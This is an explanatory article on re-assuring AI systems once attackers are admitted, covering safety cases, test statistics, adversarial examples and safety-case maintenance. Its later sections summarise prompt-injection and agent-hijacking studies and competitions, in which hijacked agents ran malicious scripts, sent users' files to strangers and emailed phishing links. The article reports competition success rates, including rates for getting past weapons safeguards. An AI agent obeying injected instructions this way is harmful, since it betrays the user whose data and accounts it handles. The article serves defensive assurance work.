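# Retrofitting adversarial threat models onto AI systems validated on benign inputs

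## Systems approved on the assumption that nobody is attacking them

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, somebody usually checks that it behaves acceptably. This may involve a few weeks of trial use, a standard set of test questions, or formal approval by a regulator. In many cases the testers use ordinary inputs, meaning the photographs, requests or sensor readings that the system receives in normal use, and nobody tries hard to find an input that makes it fail. If someone who does try later appears among the system's users, or among the people whose data reach it, the owner has to work out how far it can still rely on the old approval. Retrofitting a threat model means adding protections to a system already in service against attackers whom the original approval left out.

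Validation means showing that a system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. In certification, an authority confirms that a design meets a set of written rules. The EU's AI Act uses a related term, conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. AI developers more often talk of evaluation, which means running a model on a collection of tasks and scoring the results. All of these processes produce evidence about the conditions that the testers chose.

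In an invented example, a mid-sized company tested an email assistant that could read and file an employee's messages and send messages on the employee's behalf. The company ran 20,000 ordinary messages through it, all from its own staff, and saw no harmful action, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person or deleting something anybody needed. The company approved the assistant, and some months later it began to receive mail from outsiders. Anyone who knew the address could then send it text to read.

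### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method for advanced AI and notes that six industries in the UK already use it. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) sets out the standard names for the parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is what ultimately supports the claim, such as test results, design documents or field experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

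The email assistant's top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for handling staff mail. Nobody can test a statement that broad, so the company breaks it down into smaller ones: the assistant sends information only to people entitled to it, it deletes nothing of value, and an employee can stop it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the same procedure for AI models, with threat modelling and expert review guiding the choice of sub-claims. Under the first sub-claim the company places its 20,000 clean results. (How much a clean run of that length proves is a statistical question of its own.)

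The trial supports a claim about next year's mail only if that mail resembles the trial's, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this condition in the diagram. Its worked example is a hypothetical case that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. Part of the evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking a dangerous system offline, which counts only when combined with a side-claim that the testing represents real-world conditions.

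A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. "Outsiders can now write to the assistant" is a defeater for the side-claim, but it gives no reason to doubt the test record. The assistant did handle 20,000 messages without harm, and it would probably do so again if the company gave it the same messages.

### Threat models and the benign-input assumption

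Safety engineers and security engineers have traditionally worked separately, under different standards. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. The security engineer's basic document is the threat model, which states who may attack, what they want, what they know and can access, and how much effort they can put in.

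*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens (training or deployment), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, control what it produces, or extract private information. Capabilities range from controlling part of the training data to only sending queries and seeing the answers. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the system fully, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about its insides.

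It is often wrong to assume that an attacker is ignorant. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed a research vehicle with automated driving. They considered attackers with sophisticated skills and expert knowledge, because once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one and practise on it.

Any threat model used for testing should also specify the attacker's effort, which the taxonomy does not include, because a system may withstand ten attempts and fail on the ten-thousandth. A usable threat model for the email assistant could describe an outsider with an ordinary email account who wants a copy of a confidential message. This person knows which product the company uses, cannot see its internals, can send it any text, and is willing to spend a week and send several hundred messages.

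The company's original safety case contained nothing of the kind. It rested on the benign-input assumption, the premise, stated or not, that inputs come from ordinary use and accident and that none will be adversarial. An adversarial input is one that someone chooses because it makes the system fail. The assumption comes in three forms, and one can stop holding for a system while the others still hold.

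The cooperative-users form of the assumption is that the people operating the system want it to work. Clymer and colleagues include, among their sample claims about deployment that a developer would have to justify, the claim that companies with fine-tuning access (permission to train the model further) will follow the terms of service. A developer who asserts this without justification is assuming cooperative users. In a subtler version that they also describe, evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) than all its users together put in after release. An evaluation can therefore include some hostile users and still underestimate how hard real ones will try.

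The honest-data form assumes that nobody has planted anything misleading in the material a system learns from or reads while it works. An attacker can break this assumption during training by inserting or altering training examples, which is called data poisoning. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in outside material and not from the user, as a separate class of attack. The employee who owns the mailbox may be careful and loyal and still receive an email that contains such instructions.

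In the isolated-system form, the assumption is that attackers cannot reach the system at all. The classic example is the "air gap", a physical separation between a control system and outside networks. Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that the gap is often a myth, and they reject the idea that specially built hardware and software are immune to malware. The email assistant was isolated in a sense before the change, because only staff could write to it. When the company opened the mailbox to outsiders, it gave up that isolation and could no longer assume that the data was honest.

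The assumption that nobody is attacking a system may be true in a locked control room with trained operators and no outside connection, and a developer who can show that it is saves a great deal of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for claims that safety holds only under constraints, and a documented assumption of benign inputs would fit that category.

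The car industry has put this assumption in writing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification or performance of a function such as automated driving falls short. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", ISO's term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Someone who reads a safety case built on this standard at least knows what to look for elsewhere. An unwritten assumption is much harder to deal with, because nobody can look up which claims depend on it.

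### Accident, foreseeable misuse and attack

The ISO scope relies on a simple distinction, though some cases are hard to classify. A car with automated driving can illustrate both the distinction and the hard cases.

In an accident, nobody intends the failure or misuses the system. For example, a car's camera fails, the cruise control loses its input, and the car makes an emergency stop in moving traffic.

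Foreseeable misuse is use that a system's maker did not intend but could have predicted. For example, after months of trouble-free assisted driving, a driver who still wants to arrive safely may carelessly stop watching the road. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's text, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

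An attacker wants the system to fail. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how an attacker could feed falsified data to the part of their research vehicle that sets its target speed, triggering the emergency brake when they chose, such as in the middle of a junction.

A failed camera and an attacker can both stop the car, and the harm may be identical. Bloomfield and colleagues list a hardware cause and a malicious cause under a single hazard in their hazard log. But the timing differs. Cameras do not fail more often at junctions, so an engineer can use failure records to estimate how often a dead camera will stop a car in a dangerous place. An attacker waits until the car is at a junction, and failure records contain no information about how often that will happen.

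The Act does not clearly separate misuse from attack, because its definition does not mention intent and providers can often foresee attacks. Vassilev and colleagues are clearer, defining attacks on a system's availability or integrity as "deliberate interference". Intent matters for assurance because a deliberate adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail.

### High accuracy and easy failure

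Machine learning acquired the benign-input assumption from the way researchers measure success. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, observes that most work in the field has traditionally assumed that examples are "independent and identically distributed". In practice, a researcher collects a large set of labelled images, trains a model on most of them, and scores it on the rest. The score fairly estimates how the model will do on similar images, but it doesn't measure how the model will do on images someone picks to defeat it.

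Security researchers knew about this problem early. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system trained to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter. Researchers discovered the problem in image-recognition neural networks in 2013.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest pixel change that would make the network misclassify them. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks read handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.64% on test images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an average change of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. In today's terms, the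 attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 100%.

The comparison with random noise matters to anyone who relies on ordinary testing. Szegedy and colleagues gave the same network images with random noise of size 0.1, well above the size of the adversarial changes, and its error rate was 0%. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, the error rate was 5%. There were failures close to every image, but random noise almost never hit them. The paper describes them as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling around an example. Images made to defeat one network also defeated others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so an attacker may not need access to the target.

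So a network can be more than 98% accurate on unaltered images and still fail on every attacked one. Training against attacks has since narrowed this gap but not closed it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the most robust catalogued model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.28% accurate under a standard attack, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). On the larger ImageNet collection, the corresponding figures for the best of four robust models are 79.7% and 62.3%, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Language models that accept images also have this weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) reports near-zero performance under image attack for models without a defence.

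### Patching or rebuilding

The company with the email assistant now needs re-assurance, which means showing again, under a new threat model, that an approved system is acceptably safe. It can do two things with its existing safety case.

Patching a safety case means keeping its structure and adding or changing claims and evidence where the new threat affects them. The company would keep its tree of claims and add a branch, perhaps a claim that outside mail cannot cause the assistant to send anything, supported by tests of some new protection.

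Rebuilding a safety case means basing the argument on a new hazard and threat analysis, then deciding item by item which old evidence still supports it. The company would start by asking who can get text in front of the assistant and what they could gain by it. It would base its claims on the answers, and only then go back to the 20,000 messages. Those messages would probably still count as evidence that the assistant handles staff mail competently, but they would not show how it handles text from outsiders.

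Patching is cheaper, and there is a reasonable argument for it besides cost. Attackers do not make the assistant any worse at filing staff mail, so the trial's results on that task are still useful. The argument for rebuilding is that claims that never mention attackers may still depend on the benign-input assumption. For example, the sub-claim that an employee can stop the assistant was convincing partly because harmful actions were expected to be rare and to look odd, which would help the employee notice them. An attacker will try to make them look like normal business. A patch that adds a branch for outside mail but leaves this sub-claim unchanged does not fix that problem. Whether patching is good enough therefore depends on whether the company can find every place where its old argument assumed that nobody was trying to make the assistant fail.

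## What cooperative testing proves once an attacker picks the inputs

The company in the invented example had 20,000 clean messages in its trial. We can use fairly simple statistics to work out what that result shows, and how much of it still holds when an attacker chooses the messages.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the assistant does something harmful on a fraction p of ordinary messages, and the company tests it on n of them, each chosen independently at random. The assistant passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make passing all n tests less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot rule out, called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is very close to 3/n for large n.

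For 20,000 messages, the upper bound is 1.5 failures per 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a clean trial of this length can't show that.

Engineers use this calculation to support safety claims. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The paper also lists the conditions that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches to the method. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in real use, the runs must be independent, and the testers must notice every failure. It is already somewhat doubtful that the email trial met the last condition, because if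 the assistant copied a message to the wrong person and nobody noticed, the company counted that message as clean.

The condition on the distribution matters most here. Let Q be the distribution of ordinary staff mail, which gives the probability of each possible message turning up. The 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate under Q. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the general point that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They add that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to use a result from one environment to make a prediction for another.

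### How far the result carries over to different inputs

Some of the result does carry over if the new mail is not too different from the old. Let Q′ be the distribution of the new mail, and suppose that no message is more than k times as likely under Q′ as it was under Q. Let F be the set of messages on which the assistant does harm. Then:

failure rate under Q′ = sum of Q′(x) over all x in F ≤ sum of k × Q(x) over all x in F = k × failure rate under Q

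(For continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, the probabilities become densities and the sums become integrals.)

With k = 100, the company's bound rises from 1.5 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 100. In the next 20,000 messages it might see 300 harmful actions, where the old bound allowed three. The 20,000 tests now give only the bound that 200 would have given before, since 3/200 is also 1.5%.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive this rule for systems that face a few distinct classes of demand. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. The 95% bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the scale factor is 51 and the bound rises to about 51 in 1,000 (an exact calculation gives 40). Adding 300 tests in that class lowers the bound to about 2.2 in 1,000. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying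 SW as "proven in use"*, had made the same recommendation on an engineers' mailing list, explaining that a radically different pattern of use can massively raise the failure rate, but that deliberately spreading tests evenly makes the estimate much less sensitive to such changes.

This is an easy and sensible remedy when nobody intends the change as an attack. It doesn't work against an attacker, because the calculation allows the mix *between* classes to change but assumes that the mix *within* each class stays the same. Even if the company added 300 typical messages from outsiders to its trial, the attacker would still send an atypical one.

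An attacker also makes the worst case likely. If the company merges with another firm and its mail changes by a factor of up to 100, the extra messages may well be harmless, and the failure rate may hardly change. An attacker who knew F and had to stay within the same factor would put all the extra weight on F, raising the failure rate to the limit.

In practice, attackers don't have to keep Q′ within any factor of Q. Staff do not normally send each other text written to hijack an email assistant. If such a message has probability zero under Q and the attacker sends it, the ratio of Q′ to Q has a zero in the denominator, so no finite k exists and the company's tests can't guarantee a failure rate below 100%.

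Very rare messages weaken the bound almost as much as impossible ones. If an attacker sends a single message over and over, and its probability in ordinary mail was one in a million, then k is a million, far above the value of about 6,700 at which the bound becomes useless. Almost any particular email of more than a few sentences is rarer than one in a million.

More testing of the same kind does not rescue the argument. To keep the bound at 1.5 in 10,000 with k = 100, the company would need 2 million clean messages, and with k at a million it would need 20 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), ran into a similar wall without any attackers. For a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, they calculated an expected test time of over a million years on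 one copy, or 114 years on 10,000 copies. (Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee covering every input within a set distance of a given one, avoids the problem inside that distance because it does not depend on how often each input occurs.)

### Years of service as evidence

An owner may have no trial results, only a long record of trouble-free service. Engineers call an argument from such a record a "proven in use" claim. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function, far more than the arithmetic requires. They object that the arithmetic is valid only if the distribution of future inputs is "not merely similar; but identical" to that of the logged inputs.

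Their example is critical software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. While the mode is on, the software doesn't do its normal job. The service record contains no examples of this, since maintenance is not normal use, and the client may not know that the mode exists. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, however good the record was. In a footnote, they add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously. In the notation above, the combination has a probability of zero under Q but close to one when the insider chooses the inputs.

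Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, are more sceptical than the statisticians and doubt that most software has a stable failure rate to estimate. They too mention hidden features that a malicious actor sets to trigger under chosen conditions, perhaps after years of normal operation. The dispute makes little difference to the email company, because both sides accept that a service record is no guide once the pattern of use has changed.

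### An attacker who searches at random

So far the attacker has known which message to send. A blind attacker knows nothing about the assistant and sends it messages that look like ordinary mail, hoping the assistant will fail on one. Butler and Finelli give the chance of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate per input. If the true failure rate equals the company's bound, 20,000 messages have about a 95% chance of causing at least one failure.

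This follows directly from the definition of the bound, which is the failure rate at which a run of 20,000 would stay clean only 5% of the time. A blind attacker is repeating the company's trial and hoping for the opposite result. If the true rate is lower, the search takes longer:

| True failure rate | 500 tries | 5,000 tries | 20,000 tries | 200,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 7% | 53% | 95% | nearly 100% |
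| 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 26% | 95% |

The outsider in the company's threat model was willing to send several hundred messages, so that person would probably fail if they chose the messages blindly. This should not reassure the company much, because someone who can get their own copy of the product can make the 20,000 tries in private. Hardly any attacker is completely blind, either. In the image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise almost never found the failures that a directed search found every time.

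An attacker also gains more from a failure than an ordinary user loses. At the company's bound, a member of staff encounters a failure about once in 6,700 messages and moves on to the next. An attacker who finds the same failure keeps the message and sends it again. If the failure is repeatable, the failure rate on that attacker's mail is 100% from then on, and it may be just as high at every other company with the same assistant.

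### Independence, memory and chance

Real mail arrives in threads, newsletters and near-copies. If the 20,000 messages amount to 2,000 groups of ten near-identical ones, the company has run closer to 2,000 tests, and the bound is nearer to 15 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors don't have to assume independence. They can include their doubts about it in the calculation, which gives more cautious bounds. This method accounts for repetitive test data, but the data still have to come from the right distribution.

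Memory is harder to deal with. Bishop and Povyakalo can treat tests of a nuclear protection system as independent because operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so it always starts from the same state. Daniels and Tudor give an example without such a reset, in which a program adds one to a stored counter at every run and the counter overflows at 65,536. The program passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next one. An email assistant that keeps notes on earlier messages also carries memory between runs, and an attacker could use one harmless-looking message to set up a later one.

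An ordinary program handles a given input the same way every time it starts from the same state, but a language model's output is partly random. Each message therefore has its own probability of causing a failure, and p is the average of those probabilities over Q. The 3/n bound still holds for fresh messages from Q. But a message that passed once may fail the next time, so a trial with no failures doesn't show that even the tested messages are safe. An attacker can exploit this by sending the same message repeatedly. If a message causes a failure 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 25 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one failure.

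Randomness hinders the attacker somewhat, because an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time. The effect is small if an attack works half the time, since five attempts then have about a 97% chance of at least one success.

### The US agent-hijacking study

The mathematics shows that the old bound *can* become useless, but finding out whether it does for a particular system requires attacking real models. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published such a study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute also released its test code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Agent hijacking is prompt injection against an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a file store.

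CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while doing it the agent reads material that contains an injected task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injected task.

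The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with attackers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

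The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% was a good measure of how often the model fell for known attacks, but a poor guide to what a motivated attacker could do. Including some attacks in the tests therefore doesn't solve the problem with Q. A fixed collection of attacks is itself a distribution, and a new attack can fall outside it just as an attack falls outside ordinary mail. This problem has become more pressing as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that OpenAI had therefore trained a stronger automated attacker.

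CAISI also added tasks in which the agent would run a program from an untrusted address, send a user's files to a stranger in bulk, or email personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. It frequently got the agent to do all three. Across five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, the average success rate was 57%. Success rates and likely damage both varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy, and the likely damage was very serious.

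When the team tried each of these attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. Some combinations of attack and task must therefore have almost never worked, and repetition helped mainly with those that worked some of the time. A company that wants to estimate its own risk needs the separate figures for each task and the number of attempts an attacker would get.

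### Results on newer models

Public competitions offer the best evidence on whether the problem has gone away since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran a challenge with the UK institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3% of the time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later prompt injection competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To win, an attacker generally had to get the agent to do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming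 Competition* stresses that every model failed at least once.

These percentages are not comparable with CAISI's 81% because they count every failed attempt made while developing an attack, whereas the 81% is the success rate of one finished attack. For a fairer comparison, Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Those attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on the weakest model, but most came from contests against weaker models, so the results probably overstate how robust the stronger models are. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who finds a way past a strong model can evidently often reuse it on others.

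The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 messages has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 7% for the blind attacker above. The 92% figure overstates the danger to a typical company, because the participants could see the agent's whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Success also varied by scenario, and nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 that were scored.

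Gray Swan has since held further rounds, the latest in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For a separate contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates per attempt across 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker also covers hostile users who ask for help with weapons. Single attempts get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. The corresponding rates for Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%.

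Willison (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, describing a challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 by sending it email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 5 in 10,000 for similar attackers seeking this secret from this set-up. Even that is optimistic, because people who try repeatedly learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. The result still matters because, unlike the company's 20,000 messages, it comes from people who were trying to cause a failure.

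### The old evidence that survives

Most of the company's mail still comes from its own staff, and the trial is still good evidence of how the assistant handles that mail. Suppose 1% of messages are now hostile and the assistant fails on every one of them. The overall failure rate is then about 1%, but the old bound of 1.5 in 10,000 still applies to the other 99% of the mail. The bound holds only if hostile messages leave nothing in the assistant's memory that affects how it treats the rest, and only for the version the company tested. Daniels and Tudor point out that a changed program needs new tests unless someone can justify keeping the old results, and retraining the assistant to resist attacks is a change to the program.

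The company's knowledge of the consequences of a failure also remains valid. If an employee can recover a deleted message for 30 days, or nobody can recall a document once it has left the company, that is true whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. But the company can't keep its estimate of the *average* harm, because a misdirected email in ordinary use usually contains nothing important, while an attacker will go for the most damaging document within reach.

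Records of accidental faults also remain useful. If the mail server drops its connection twice a month, the company can still use its logs to estimate how often the assistant will have to recover from a dropped connection. If an attacker can also bring the connection down, that estimate covers only the accidental drops.

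## Which parts of a safety case change when attackers are admitted

The company's 20,000 messages are at the bottom of its safety case. Above them are claims about how staff set up the assistant, what training they had and what happens when something goes wrong, and an attacker may affect any of these. In 2013, Netkachova and Bloomfield, with Robert Stroud of the safety consultancy Adelard, examined an outline safety case for a small device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump (which feeds a drug to a patient at a controlled rate). They went through it claim by claim to see what would have to change if somebody might attack the device.

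### A device's safety case, before and after

The top claim, that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably, splits into a claim about now and a claim about the future. The device is acceptable now if its configuration is right, its users have the right training, and the purchased device is sound. Buyers normally trust a purchased device because somebody evaluated a sample, so the case also needs a claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to that sample. The claim about the future is that the device, or something around it, will detect events such as a failed component and respond to them. The argument for this claim covers "all (benign) events", which makes the benign-input assumption explicit.

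| Claim in the original case | Change to the claim | New support it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deployed device delivers its service | Gains new claims beside it | A written threat model, and perhaps a claim about recovery |
| It will go on doing so | Now covers malicious events | Ways to detect attacks and respond to them |
| The configuration is right | None | Independent checks, and limits on who can use the set-up tools |
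| Users have the right training | None | Security awareness, and training on any redesigned features |
| The supplied device matches the evaluated one | None | Protection against tampering on the way |
| The safety properties hold | Now covers security properties | Checks that security features do not obstruct safety functions |
| Vulnerabilities and hazards are under control | Gains sub-claims | Analysis of development tools and of the organisations involved |
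| The design is sound | Now covers more deployment risks | Security controls, and changes to how people use the device |
| (none) | New | Confidentiality |
| (none) | New | The service does not help anyone attack it or others |

The diagram grows from 16 numbered claims to 22. Confidentiality is new because a safety engineer usually has no reason to keep anything secret. An attacker may want the device's control algorithms for their own sake, or may use product details to plan an attack. In a later paper on smart devices, Netkachova, Bloomfield and two colleagues add that even the safety assessment needs some protection, since knowing which techniques the assessors used helps a capable attacker. The claim about attacks on others is included because a pump could be safe for its patient and still give someone a way into the hospital's network.

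The claims that keep their wording are the easiest to overlook. "Users have the right training" reads the same after attackers are considered, but the old training records cover only ordinary operation. An engineer searching the case for sentences about security would miss it. The supply-chain claim is similar. Netkachova and Bloomfield call it tricky to support even without attackers, because small changes to digital systems make it hard to say what counts as equivalent. For the email company, this claim would be that the supplier is still running the version the company tested.

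Existing security catalogues can provide some of the new support. For the configuration claim, they list controls such as least privilege (giving each user only the access they need) and separation of duties.

They conclude that "a significant portion" of the case will have to address security explicitly, and that this will sometimes require substantial changes to the design as well as the paperwork. This is their judgement from a skeleton case for an unnamed device, so it doesn't support a percentage. Still, the changes affect nearly every branch of a fairly simple tree, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to deal with attackers by adding one branch.

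### Whether the hazards stay the same

Netkachova and Bloomfield also remark that the hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident may change. This is convincing for an infusion pump. The pump can deliver too much of a drug, too little, or none, and an attacker can hardly add to that list.

The likelihoods can change a great deal when attackers are admitted. Suppose the pump has an alarm and a separate flow limiter, and each fails by accident on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, we can multiply the two rates and find that both fail together on one occasion in a million. That calculation doesn't apply if an attacker can disable both through the same maintenance connection, because the chance of losing both is then the chance that the attacker gets in.

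The remark needed some qualification even in 2013, because the same analysis elsewhere mentions "new hazards" when discussing leaked information. AI agents raise a bigger difficulty, because an agent chooses its actions to pursue a goal, and prompt injection lets an attacker replace that goal.

The email company had worried about confidential documents going to the wrong person and about lost messages. A list of office filing mistakes would probably not include the phishing emails that hijacked agents sent in CAISI's tests. The company could describe its hazards more broadly, since "the assistant sends a message it should not send" covers both the misdirected document and the phishing. But most of what it knew about the original hazard would not apply to phishing, because it had estimated the harm, and the chance that an employee would notice, with misdirected documents in mind.

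Whether the list of hazards stays complete depends largely on how the owner drew it up. An assistant that can only read, file, delete and send messages is limited to those four kinds of action whatever its goal, so a list based on actions can stay complete if it includes combinations. For example, sending a document out and then deleting the sent copy is worse than doing either alone. But nobody can list everything that an agent able to run programs might do. For that kind of agent, the 2013 remark probably doesn't hold, and new likelihoods for the old hazards won't be enough.

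### A risk assessment for systems that already have a safety case

Netkachova and Bloomfield designed their risk assessment for owners who already have a safety case and need to add security to it. They contrast this with work in avionics that aimed to build an integrated approach from scratch. The assessment has eight steps, which the assessors may repeat:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its valuable assets, and collect existing analyses, including the old safety case.
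2. Identify who might attack and in what general ways.
3. Refine the models of the system until they are detailed enough to analyse those threats.
4. Go through the architecture looking for consequences, vulnerabilities and existing protections.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on large consequences and on differences from the existing system.
6. Match attackers to scenarios and rank the results by risk.
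7. Review the layers of protection, test how sensitive the conclusions are to doubtful assumptions, and add protections where necessary.
8. Report to the people who have to decide.

The team builds the revised safety case alongside these steps. Step 6 requires grading attackers, and the later paper on smart devices has a five-level scale for this. The lowest level is someone without access to the system, who may run attack programs that other people wrote. The highest is an expert who builds special tools and a large test bed, coordinates several attacks and can influence expert insiders. With such a scale, an assessor who dismisses a scenario as "unlikely" has to say which attackers that applies to.

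Security measures can also make a system less safe. A password that keeps strangers out of an infusion pump may also keep out a nurse in an emergency. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a seven-step version of the assessment with a separate step in which assessors resolve such conflicts and document their decisions. The smart-device paper suggests that where the threat and the safety demands are both high, the system may need a manual override of the security policy. An attacker could try to use that override too.

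### Tracing the damage through the old argument

Once an owner knows what has changed, it still has to find every claim the change affects. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* offers a method for this, developed partly from discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble following the knock-on effects of a change through long, poorly structured documents.

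The method starts from a diagram of the safety case's claims, evidence and context (including assumptions and operating limits). In the damage phase, the engineer recognises a challenge, marks the element it applies to, and traces the consequences. In the recovery phase, the engineer decides on a repair, then works down from the highest damaged claim until the argument reaches sound evidence again. If the repair damages another element, the process starts over.

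Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. Doubt about a piece of context affects the claim it belongs to and everything beneath that claim, because the lower claims inherit the context.

Admitting attackers means dropping the benign-input assumption. That assumption is context and usually belongs at or near the top of the case, so under this second rule, dropping it puts almost the whole tree in doubt, including the email company's sub-claim that an employee can stop the assistant.

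Kelly and McDermid admit that the rule is pessimistic. It marks what a change might affect, and an engineer then has to decide which of those parts the change does affect. They recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer decides there is no impact. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a later literature review, found the same pessimism in the methods it surveyed and noted that engineers in industry still do this work by hand. An owner may have to check 60 claims to find the 15 that need changing.

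The method also works only if someone has written the assumption down. Kelly and McDermid warn that context is often "assumed knowledge", and an engineer can't mark an element that isn't in the diagram. If the benign-input assumption is missing, the owner would have to add it to the old case, at the highest claim that depends on it, before withdrawing it.

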